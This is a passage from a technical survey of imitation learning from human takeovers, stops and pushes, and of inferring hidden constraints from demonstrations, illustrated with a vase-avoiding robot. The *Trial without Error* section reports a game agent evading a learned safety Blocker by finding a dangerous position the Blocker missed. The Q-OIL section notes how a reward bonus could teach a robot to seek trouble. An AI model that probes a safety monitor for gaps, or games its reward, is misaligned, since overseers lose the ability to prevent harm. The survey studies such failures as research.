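With enough rounds and enough data in each, the extra cost grows only linearly with the length of the run:

$$J_c(\hat\pi) \le J_c(\pi^*) + u\,T\epsilon + O(1).$$

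Here $\epsilon$ is the lowest error rate a single policy could achieve on the states visited during training, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The last term does not grow with $T$.

For a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the cloning bound allows an extra cost of 100, equivalent to 1 at every step. Ignoring the constant term, DAgger's bound allows an extra cost of 1 if $u = 1$ and 5 if $u = 5$. In the racing game, DAgger learned from about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track.

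The size of $u$ depends on whether the expert could repair the mistake. If the robot turns one cell too early, it loses only a step or two. But if a broken vase counts as a cost on every later step, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. The guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible harm. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can beat the quadratic rate, even if it can query the expert as it acts.

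Cloning can also do better than the quadratic bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a version that maximises the probability of the expert's actions over whole demonstrations. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the gap between the copy's runs and the expert's shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. This bound does not depend on the length of the run. A longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, which can offset the longer run. The quadratic bound applies when only the error rate per step is known.

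### Letting the person decide when to step in

DAgger is awkward for human experts. They have to either indicate how they would steer while the learned policy drives, or share control with a policy that takes over at random. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that experts then feel a lag in the controls and overcorrect, which makes their steering labels less reliable. Letting a partly trained policy drive can also be dangerous.

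In the "human-gated" version of DAgger, the robot drives until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control to the robot. The learner adds only these recoveries to its data, so every new example shows a person in full control steering out of an unsafe region.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All the policies started with behavioural cloning on the same 10,000 examples. The behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The evaluation used only five arrangements of obstacles, so the difference between the two forms of DAgger could easily be due to chance. HG-DAgger also depends on a person noticing danger quickly enough to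 react.

HG-DAgger trains several neural networks on the same data and measures how much their outputs disagree, which Kelly and colleagues call doubt. It also uses the takeovers to set a doubt threshold, which is the average doubt at the most recent quarter of takeovers. In simulation, runs that began above this threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that began below it.

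Later methods differ in who decides on a takeover and how the learner uses the data from it. ThriftyDAgger, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes it, bases the decision on how novel and risky a state is. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) divides the methods into three groups by how they use the data. Some retrain the whole policy, as HG-DAgger does, so the robot improves only after the next round of training. Others use the takeovers in reinforcement learning, which requires the robot to explore. The third group keeps the original policy unchanged and learns a small correction to add to its output.

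The reinforcement learning methods need not assume that the person does the task well. *RLIF* (2023) gives the robot a negative reward when a takeover begins and lets it learn on its own what to do instead. The reasoning is that someone may recognise that a robot is about to fail at a task they can't do themselves.

### What the learner can conclude when nobody intervenes

Most of a supervised run passes without a takeover, and HG-DAgger discards those stretches. Yet the owner who lets the robot carry on has also made a choice. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model this choice directly. They assume that a person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, and so relies on a prediction of it. If $a_h$ is the action the person would take, the probability of an intervention is

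$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s, a_h) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \tilde\pi}[Q(s,a)] - k\big).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. $\tilde\pi$ is the person's mental model of the robot, and $k$ is the effort of intervening. People intervene when their own action seems better than the one they expect from the robot by more than $k$.

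Suppose the robot's first step commits it to one of the two routes across the room, $k = 2$, and the owner expects the robot to go straight. If her vase penalty is 10, the way round is better by 6, and she stays silent with probability $1 - \Phi(4)$, about 0.003%. If her penalty is 5, the way round is better by only 1, and she stays silent 84% of the time, so her silence is strong evidence that she cares little about the vase. But if she wrongly expects the robot to go round, she sees no gain from stepping in and stays silent 98% of the time, whatever her penalty is. A learner that ignored her expectations would still conclude from her silence that she cares little about the vase.

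MILE therefore learns the mental model and the policy together, from steps with and without interventions. After one round of 15 runs, it had the best or joint-best result in four simulated tasks. However, the simulated people in these tests intervened according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage over the other methods.

Real people seem to follow a different rule. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs, and used a well-trained policy to estimate the value of every state and action. The robot's actions just before takeovers were hardly worse than its actions at other times. People stepped in when the robot was not making progress, after the value of its situation had stopped rising for a while or had fallen.

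If so, silence is weaker evidence than the formula implies, because a person waiting to see whether the robot recovers also stays silent during the steps that got it stuck.

Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated human that intervenes with one probability when recent progress falls below a threshold and with another otherwise. Tests with it ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people. Rankings from a model based on single bad actions and from a random model matched less closely. The perfect match is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had tuned the rule to human data and compared only six methods.

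### Getting more from each takeover

The same recordings cast doubt on whether a robot should copy what people do during a takeover. The participants' corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. *ROVE* (2026) also treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad data. It works with humanoid robots, which are hard to control remotely.

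Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, uses corrections as hints about where to explore. It adds a bonus to the reward on every step where a person was in control. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state includes the rewards that follow it, so the bonus would spread back to the steps before the takeover. The robot would then learn to get into trouble so that someone would help. To prevent this, Q-OIL keeps two estimates of value. One uses the task reward alone. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the first estimate, so the bonus does not spread to earlier steps. The bonus has less influence as takeovers become rare.

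With a single robot arm, Q-OIL raised success rates by 10 to 50% over other methods and required about 30% less human effort. One person supervised all of that training. Teegavarapu and colleagues also improved a pretrained model that controls two arms from camera images and instructions. The improved model put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never completed the task. In a pouring task, the model succeeded in 70% of attempts and the competing method in 30%, but each had only ten attempts.

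Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, extract more from a takeover by applying it to states the robot has not yet reached. Before the robot acts, a simple model predicts where it will be over the next 10 steps if it repeats its current action, and a screen shows the person this path. If the path ends in a crash, the person takes over. The learner then assumes that the person's action $a_h$ would also beat the robot's action $a_r$ in each of the next $L$ predicted states $\tilde s$. It trains the policy to lower

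$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \beta \log \pi(a_r \mid \tilde s)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with each action's log-probability as its score. The method also clones the person's actions from the takeover.

Suppose the robot is three cells short of the vase and the owner steers left. With $L = 2$, the method correctly labels left as better than forward in the next two cells as well. With $L = 6$, it applies the same label to cells beyond the vase, where going left leads away from the door. Cai and colleagues prove that a longer horizon covers more of the states the robot will visit but makes the labels less accurate. In their driving tests, $L = 4$ worked best.

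Those tests used a simulated road with heavy traffic and a person holding a gamepad. The table gives results after 10,000 training steps for the methods that learned from takeovers and after 20,000 steps of demonstrations for cloning.

| Method | Steps controlled by the person | Test runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression, a successor of HG-DAgger | 5,200 | 23% |
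| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Proxy Value Propagation, which learns to prefer the person's actions | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 | 76% |

The human driver completed 95%. Training with the new method took 12 minutes. In a separate test with a simulated expert, removing the preferences over predicted states cut the success rate from 81% to 42%, so these preferences accounted for much of the gain.

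Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the best correction, but the robot arm recordings contradict this. The assumption may hold better in driving, where the right response to an approaching car is often obvious, than in threading a bottle into a pocket. They ran all their experiments in simulation.

### Pushing the robot's arm

A person standing next to a robot arm can push it instead of temporarily taking over its actions. Most robots yield to the push and then return to their planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat the push as evidence that the plan was wrong, and have the robot replan the rest of the task while it is still under way.

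They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the height of the robot's hand or the tilt of the cup it carries. $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the total of each feature along a path $\xi$, and $\theta$ lists the weights, so the reward of the path is $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. The push bends the planned path $\xi_R$ into a corrected path $\xi_H$, as the choice formula's treatment of physical corrections describes. The robot then changes its estimated weights by

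$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big).$$

A feature's weight rises if the feature is higher along the corrected path and falls if it is lower. This rule follows from Bayesian inference with some approximations. The derivation assumes that people are more likely to choose corrections that raise the reward and require little effort, and that the robot starts with a normal distribution over the weights. The step size $\alpha$ is the variance of that distribution, so each push changes the weights more when the initial weights are less certain.

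Suppose an arm is carrying coffee too high above a table. Along the planned path, the height feature totals 6 and the tilt feature 0, and both weights are 0. The owner pushes the arm down and accidentally tips the cup. The corrected path has a height of 4 and a tilt of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$,

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = (0, 0) + 0.1 \times (4 - 6,\; 0.5 - 0) = (-0.2,\; 0.05).$$

The robot now carries the cup lower, as the owner wanted, but it has also learned to like tilting it.

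Losey and colleagues solve this by updating only the feature that changed most, which gives $(-0.2, 0)$. If the person also wants to change the tilt, they can push again. In simulations with a clumsy human, this reduced the average number of steps that needed a correction from 5.2 to 3.6.

They then ran two studies with a real robot arm. In the first, ten people pushed the arm to correct it when it carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high or over a laptop. When the robot learned from the pushes, people spent less time and used less force correcting it. They rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for a robot that yielded to the pushes without learning from them. The participants didn't find the learning robot more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

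In the second study, twelve people tried both update rules. Changing one weight at a time gave better final weights when both the height and the angle were wrong. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle but left the height less accurate. The researchers told everyone what the robot should do, so the studies tested how well people can convey a goal they have been given. Nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds.

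The update also treats each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops that assumption because a person may need several connected pushes to make one change. More fundamentally, the robot can only change the weights of features it already has. If it has no feature for the distance to a laptop, a push away from the laptop will change some other weight, or none.

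### Learning from being stopped

Sometimes a person intervenes only to prevent accidents. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn a task by reinforcement learning without causing any catastrophes. A person watched the agent play slowed-down Atari games and blocked any action that was about to cause one. The system replaced the blocked action with a safe one and penalised the agent for the attempt. After 4.5 hours, the person was permanently replaced by the Blocker, a neural network that had learned to imitate these decisions.

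The catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still played well. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked, and these never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot the penalty as it avoided the forbidden zone, and then entered the zone again.

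The scheme failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat that level and collect more points than it could on the next. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, a position the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous. An agent that gains from a catastrophe is in effect searching for such mistakes. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the training labels, the retrained Blocker reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

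The human time needed is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to see. For Pong this was

$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

The figure is low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. If a careful agent attempted only one catastrophe per 100,000 observations, teaching the Blocker the same simple rule would take 110 days of supervision. Safer agents therefore make the Blocker slower to train. All three games also had catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent.

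Saunders and colleagues label the single action that the person blocked. But people often stop a robot some time before anything goes wrong. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model a supervisor who looks ahead:

$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]\Big).$$

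The sum is the cost the supervisor expects if the agent continues with policy $\pi$. The2 parameters $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how cautious the supervisor is, and higher values lead to earlier stops. Suppose the robot is heading for the vase, and breaking it costs 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, the owner stops it with a probability of 40% three steps before the breakage and 63% at the last moment. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the probability is already 61% three steps before. If the robot's policy is to turn away in time, the probability of a stop in the same cell is zero, so a stop does not mean that the cell itself is dangerous.

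The learner infers the cost by describing each state and action with a list of features, then using Bayes' rule to find feature weights that explain both the stops and the periods without stops. In a simulated arena with five hazards, an agent that learned from 100 rounds of stops earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without them. The simulated supervisor followed the formula exactly, so this result shows only that the inference works when the formula is right.

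Poletti and colleagues therefore asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent in the arena and say when, if ever, they would stop it. They plot the answers for four of the videos. In three, the median human stopping time was close to the formula's prediction for at least one value of $\gamma$ they tried, and in the fourth no value fitted. This is a lenient test, because the best value could differ between videos. The results support the idea that people stop a robot because of what they expect it to do next, but they do not show that one formula with fixed settings predicts when people will do so.

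In 2026, robotics researchers returned to the idea of a program that learns when a person would step in. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a model to predict the probability of a takeover and gives that probability to a robot hand's policy as a measure of risk. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) detects when a robot's exploration is unproductive and steers the robot back without human help. Compared with the best earlier methods, it reduced human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, also learns when to hand control back to the policy, but keeps a person ready to take over if the program fails.

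## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

A stop or a correction shows the robot roughly where the trouble is, but a demonstration doesn't, because the expert avoids it. When the owner leads the robot around the vase, nothing breaks and nobody presses a button, but she takes 10 steps to reach a door that was 6 steps away. If an expert passes up a route with higher reward, a constraint the robot doesn't know about probably rules that route out, and the robot has to infer the constraint.

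### From rewards to constraints

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older form of this problem, looks for a reward that makes an expert's behaviour optimal. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry trace the problem to a 1964 paper by Kalman on control systems, and say that Ng and Russell carried it over to MDPs in 2000. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy IRL as a way to choose among them. They describe trajectories by features, such as the number of steps and the number of broken vases, and find the most random distribution over trajectories whose average features match those of the demonstrations. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a trajectory under this distribution is proportional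 to $e^{r(\tau)}$. This is the same choice formula used earlier for demonstrations, with every possible trajectory as an option.

Maximum-entropy IRL adjusts the weight of each feature until the model's average features match the expert's. In the vase room, the owner broke no vases, but with the penalty for a step fixed at 1 and a vase penalty of $w$, the model still takes the straight line with probability $1/(1+e^{w-4})$. This is above zero for any finite $w$, so the fitted penalty keeps growing without end. A hard constraint against breaking vases describes the owner's behaviour more simply.

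### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry keep the task reward fixed and search for a set $C$ of forbidden states and actions. Their expert prefers trajectories with more reward, as in maximum-entropy IRL, but never enters $C$:

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z(C)} \ \text{ if } \tau \text{ avoids } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ avoids } C} e^{r(\tau)}.$$

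If all constraint sets are equally probable beforehand, the most probable one given the demonstrations is the one that makes them most likely. The numerator of this likelihood doesn't depend on $C$, provided that $C$ allows everything the expert did. The best $C$ is therefore the one with the smallest $Z(C)$, which excludes as many high-reward trajectories as possible while allowing all the demonstrated ones.

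Suppose the vase room has only two routes, which share only the start and the door. If nothing is forbidden, the owner's detour has probability

$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-6}+e^{-10}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{4}} \approx 0.018.$$

If a constraint rules out the short route, the demonstrated detour is the only route left. Its probability is then 1, which is 56 times as high as without the constraint.

In a larger environment the learner can't try every set, so Scobee and Sastry build one up:

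1. The learner computes how the expert would behave if nothing more were forbidden.
2. For each single state, action or feature, it computes the share of those expected runs that would include it at least once.
3. It discards every candidate that occurs in a demonstration, and forbids the one with the largest share among the rest.
4. It repeats these steps with the new constraint in place, and stops when the next constraint would hardly improve the match between expected and demonstrated runs.

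This greedy search may miss the best set of constraints, but Scobee and Sastry prove a bound on how far it falls short. After two rounds, it has removed at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of constraints would remove, and the guarantee never falls below 63%, however many rounds it runs.

The stopping rule measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Forbidding something that occurs in a share $p$ of the expected runs lowers the divergence by $-\ln(1-p)$. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1, so the learner forbids a cell only if at least 9.5% of the expected runs pass through it. The method therefore misses prohibitions on things the expert would rarely do anyway. In a test on a 9-by-9 grid, for example, it never found that moving diagonally up and left was forbidden, because that move led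 away from the goal.

Scobee and Sastry also applied the method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot wide and learned the reward from earlier walks without the obstacle. The method found the obstacle but did not mark all of its cells, though forbidding the marked cells made the others unlikely to be visited. It also forbade three free cells. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, at the risk of more such mistakes.

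The method makes the strong assumption that the learner knows the reward and how the environment responds to actions, and the formula is exact only when those responses are deterministic. Every demonstration must also respect the constraint. If one volunteer had entered a cell at the corner of the obstacle, the learner could never have forbidden that cell.

### Which cell is forbidden?

The straight line crosses five cells between the start and the door, and the vase stands in one of them. Forbidding any one of the five blocks this route and gives the demonstration a probability of 1. The five possible constraints therefore have the same likelihood, and repeating the demonstration would not identify the right one.

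The robot will behave perfectly on this task whichever cell it forbids, but a mistake matters when the task changes. If the robot has forbidden the cell before the vase and then has to cross the room from side to side, it may refuse a harmless path or drive into the vase.

Forbidding all five cells fits the demonstration as well as forbidding one. In a room with more routes, a larger ban usually fits better, because each extra route it closes makes the demonstrated one more likely. Without some restriction, the best-fitting constraint forbids everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry suggest choosing from a list of plausible constraints, or penalising large ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* writes the penalty into the objective by subtracting a multiple of the constraint's size from its score. This favours forbidding one cell over forbidding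 five, but doesn't determine which cell to forbid.

We can't tell from a single demonstration whether the vase is forbidden or only penalised, because the detour has a probability of 0.998 under a vase penalty of 10 and a probability of 1 under a constraint.

### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Checking one cell at a time is impossible when a state is a list of joint angles and speeds. Malik, Anwar and colleagues, in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the candidates with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$. Its output is close to 1 for a permitted action and close to 0 for a forbidden one. The score of a whole trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of the scores of its steps. With $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$, the network's parameters $\theta$ should maximise

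$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\beta r(\tau_i) + \log \zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\big] - \log \int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

This is the same likelihood as before, with the network in place of a list of forbidden cells. The last term again grows with the number of rewarding trajectories that the constraint leaves open. Nobody can compute that integral directly for a robot, so the method estimates its gradient by alternating between two steps:

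1. **Policy step.** The learner trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected cost, $1-\zeta_\theta$, below a very small limit. The limit can't be zero, because the network's output never quite reaches 1 and so every action has some cost.
2. **Constraint step.** The learner compares runs of this policy with the expert's. It changes $\theta$ to raise the scores of steps the expert took and lower the scores of steps the policy took:

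$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

When the policy behaves like the expert, the two terms cancel and learning stops. An extra penalty on every score below 1 discourages unnecessary prohibitions. Training a new policy for each update would be slow, so the learner makes several updates from the same runs, reweights those runs to account for the changed constraint, and stops reusing them when the constraint has changed too much.

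In the vase room, the first policy goes straight to the door. If all five cells start with the same score, the first constraint step lowers all five equally. The robot therefore learns to avoid the whole straight line rather than the vase in particular.

Malik and colleagues tested the method on a track where an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile. The designers wanted laps, but an unconstrained agent moved back and forth on one tile. With constraints learned from an expert's laps, the agent matched the expert. The method also worked for two simulated robots that could run backwards more easily than forwards, in environments where the ground behind a certain line was off limits. One of the comparison methods did equally well in all three tests, but the constraints learned by both comparison methods forbade too much on other robots. Expert-level performance on the original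 task is therefore weak evidence that a learned constraint is correct.

### More tasks, safe sets and probabilities

The most direct way to narrow down a constraint is to watch people do other tasks in the same place. If the owner later walks through the first two cells of the straight line to fetch a book, neither cell can be forbidden. If on another day she makes a detour to avoid a path that crosses only the vase's cell, that suggests the vase's cell is the forbidden one.

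Kim and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2023. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe it as an alternation similar to the one above, but with one constraint for all $K$ tasks. For each task $i$, the learner finds the policy $\pi^i$ that earns the most under the current constraint. It then chooses the cost function that best separates these policies from the experts $\pi_E^i$:

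$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi^i) - J_c(\pi_E^i)\big].$$

If the learner wrongly forbids the first cell, its policy for fetching the book makes a detour while the owner walks straight through. The owner's path then incurs the cost of that cell and the learner's does not, so the next update reduces that cost. The method needs demonstrations of several tasks, a known reward for each, and a constraint shared by all the tasks. It can't correct a wrongly forbidden cell that no task gives anyone a reason to enter.

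CoCoRL, the method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, doesn't need the rewards. It learns which policies are certainly safe, and its argument rests on convexity. Let $f(\pi)$ list the expected totals of some features when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and suppose that the unknown cost is a weighted sum of those features, so that $J_c(\pi) = w \cdot f(\pi)$. If the demonstrated policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$ all respect the limit $d$, and a new policy's features are a weighted average of theirs, then

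$$f(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i) \quad\Rightarrow\quad J_c(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i J_c(\pi_i) \le d, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

The new policy is therefore safe, whatever the weights $w$ are and whatever the demonstrators wanted.

For example, one visitor spends 4 steps on the carpet and none by the window, and another does the reverse. A robot that spends 2 steps in each place is safe, because its cost is the average of theirs. A robot that spends 3 steps in each place might be unsafe, because a limit of 4 steps across both places would allow both visitors but forbid this robot.

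The demonstrators only have to be safe. They can be slow or inefficient, which would mislead a method that treats every detour as meaningful. The drawback is that the safe set is conservative. If the features are visits to individual cells, a weighted sum of them can represent any cost, but the safe set excludes every policy that enters a cell no demonstrator entered. Coarser features allow more policies, as long as the real cost depends only on those features.

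Other researchers accept that several constraints can fit the demonstrations and track the probability of each. In the vase room, suppose the learner starts with six equally likely possibilities: one of the five cells is forbidden, or none is. After the owner's first walk, each cell has a probability of 19.9% and "none" has 0.4%. Fetching the book then rules out two cells. If the later detour round the vase's cell also takes 4 extra steps, the probability that this cell is forbidden rises to over 96%.

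Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe several methods of this kind. A variational method, VICRL, approximates the distribution over constraints when there are too many to list. A confidence-aware method lets the user choose a confidence level and looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. After the first walk, a user who wanted 95% confidence would have to forbid all five cells, since any four would cover the true constraint with only 80% probability. A third method separates uncertainty due to too few demonstrations from randomness in the environment. None of these methods removes the ambiguity, but the robot can tell how much of its caution is due to not knowing the true constraint.

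### Experts who want different things

Most of these methods assume that all the experts pursue the same known reward. But drivers who obey the same speed limits can have different goals, since some want to arrive quickly and others prefer a scenic route. If the learner assumes that everyone is in a hurry, it may wrongly infer from the drivers on the scenic route that the fast road is off limits.

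*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its method, MOCI, takes unlabelled trajectories from several types of expert. It estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type, fits separate reward weights to each type, and then forbids unvisited states when doing so makes the full set of trajectories more likely. It repeats these steps with the new estimates. Instead of a known reward, MOCI requires a list of features that all the experts care about to different degrees. It also requires the number of types and a model of how the environment responds to actions.

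The test used a small grid with grass, rocks and water. One simulated expert preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter the water. From ten trajectories of each, MOCI recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked as forbidden some ordinary cells that neither expert had visited. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of its constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a later version of maximum-likelihood inference and 0.36 for inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

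Separating the experts explains little of that improvement. Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with a single type, fitting one set of preferences to both experts. Over 50 repetitions, the error was 0.027 with one type and 0.023 with two. The larger gain probably came from fitting the reward weights, which the older methods take as given.

Unknown rewards also create a new ambiguity, because experts who all avoid the water may be obeying a constraint or may simply dislike it. MOCI gave water a negative reward weight for both experts and also marked it as forbidden.

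### Learning without unsafe data

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the robot learns what the expert avoided by trying it itself. Its early policies take the higher-reward route, which is harmless in a simulator but could break a vase in the real world. Methods that learn only from recorded data remove this risk, but the main earlier one, ICSDICE, still needs recordings of runs that may have broken the constraint.

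*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers constraints from safe demonstrations only.

One comes from the conditions that hold at the optimum of a constrained problem, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. Leaving out how states follow one another, they are

$$-\nabla r(x) + \lambda \nabla c(x) = 0, \qquad c(x) \le 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(x) = 0.$$

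Here $c(x) \le 0$ means that $x$ is permitted, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the constraint restricts the expert. Suppose a driver's reward rises with speed, yet the driver stays at exactly 50 km/h. The slope of the reward is not zero, so $\lambda$ can't be zero, and therefore $c = 0$ at 50, which means that 50 km/h is the limit. If the learner already knows the form of the constraint, very few demonstrations can be enough. From one trajectory, Zhang and colleagues estimated a boundary at $-2.98$ for a simulated half-cheetah, close to the true value of $-3$. For a four-legged robot with the same boundary, the estimate was $-2.05$, and the robot's demonstrations also fitted the optimality conditions less well.

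The other idea supplies the missing unsafe examples. The learner trains a model of the robot's movements on the demonstrations. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and uses the model to predict the resulting paths. If a changed path would have brought more reward than the expert's, including the reward the robot could still collect afterwards, the learner labels it as a violation. Zhang and colleagues prove that these labels are correct if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, because an optimal expert would have taken any better path that was allowed.

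The argument fails if the expert is imperfect. If the owner takes 11 steps round the vase, the ordinary 10-step detour looks better than her path, so the learner labels the detour as forbidden. The label also applies to a stretch of the path, and training raises the average cost along the whole stretch, so the learner still has to work out which part was the problem.

In four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions as a share of their combined area. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, which was also given unsafe runs. For every method, they counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't test whether a method can estimate the forbidden region's size. When a planner used the learned maps, the robot spent 4% to 9% of its time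 in forbidden places, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the robot spent up to 6% of its time there because it cut corners.

In five harder simulations of walking and running robots, the method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. A blocked four-legged robot broke the constraint in 15 of 1,000 steps instead of 82, and earned slightly more reward. The method needs a known reward that changes smoothly, and its predictions are least reliable away from the demonstrations, which is where it searches for violations.

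### Learning a safety filter

Engineers often prefer to leave a working controller alone and add a filter that changes its commands only when they are dangerous. One such filter uses a control barrier function $B(x)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At each moment the filter picks the command $u$ closest to the controller's own that satisfies

$$\dot B(x,u) + \alpha\, B(x) \ge 0,$$

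where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $B$ is the distance to an obstacle and $\alpha = 1$ per second, a robot half a metre away may approach at no more than half a metre per second. It has to slow down as it gets closer, so it never arrives.

Training such a function normally requires someone to label states as safe or unsafe. Yang and Sibai instead get the labels from demonstrations, by adapting the method of Kim and colleagues to use the controller in place of the known reward. Where the expert departs from what the controller would have done, the expert is presumably avoiding something. Learned constraints also cover states where failure has become inevitable, which helps because a filter has to keep the robot out of those too.

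In simulation, filters trained on the learned labels nearly matched filters trained on the true labels in simple tasks. A car that could only steer collided in 1.8% of runs, compared with 0.3% with the true labels. The gap was much larger for a small drone, which collided in 17.1% of runs, compared with 1.5%. Part of that gap came from a training shortcut that searched a coarse grid of commands, and without it the drone collided in 9.3% of runs. Filters from two earlier methods, which learned from demonstrations without considering what the controller would have done, allowed collisions in at least 65% of runs.

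The method needs an exact description of how the robot moves and an expert who departs from the controller only for safety. Yang and Sibai met the second condition by generating the demonstrations with the same controllers and their own filter. If a human expert took a different route for some other reason, the learner would infer a needlessly cautious constraint. The results were also sensitive to the score above which a state counts as unsafe, and the researchers chose different thresholds for different tasks.

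### Safe behaviour without an explicit constraint

Since the constraint is so hard to identify, the robot may be able to learn without it. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while staying close to the expert. They measure closeness by the probability the policy assigns to the expert's recorded actions, so the limit works like adding some behavioural cloning and gives no guidance in states the expert never visited.

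Their 2026 method, SafeQIL, is about those states. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning scores a whole trajectory by multiplying the scores of its steps, which Papadopoulos and Vouros consider too strict. A run of 100 steps with a score of 0.99 each has a total score of only 0.37, and the robot gets no credit for returning to safety after a doubtful step. SafeQIL works with single steps instead. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs to the demonstrations, and the reward becomes a mixture:

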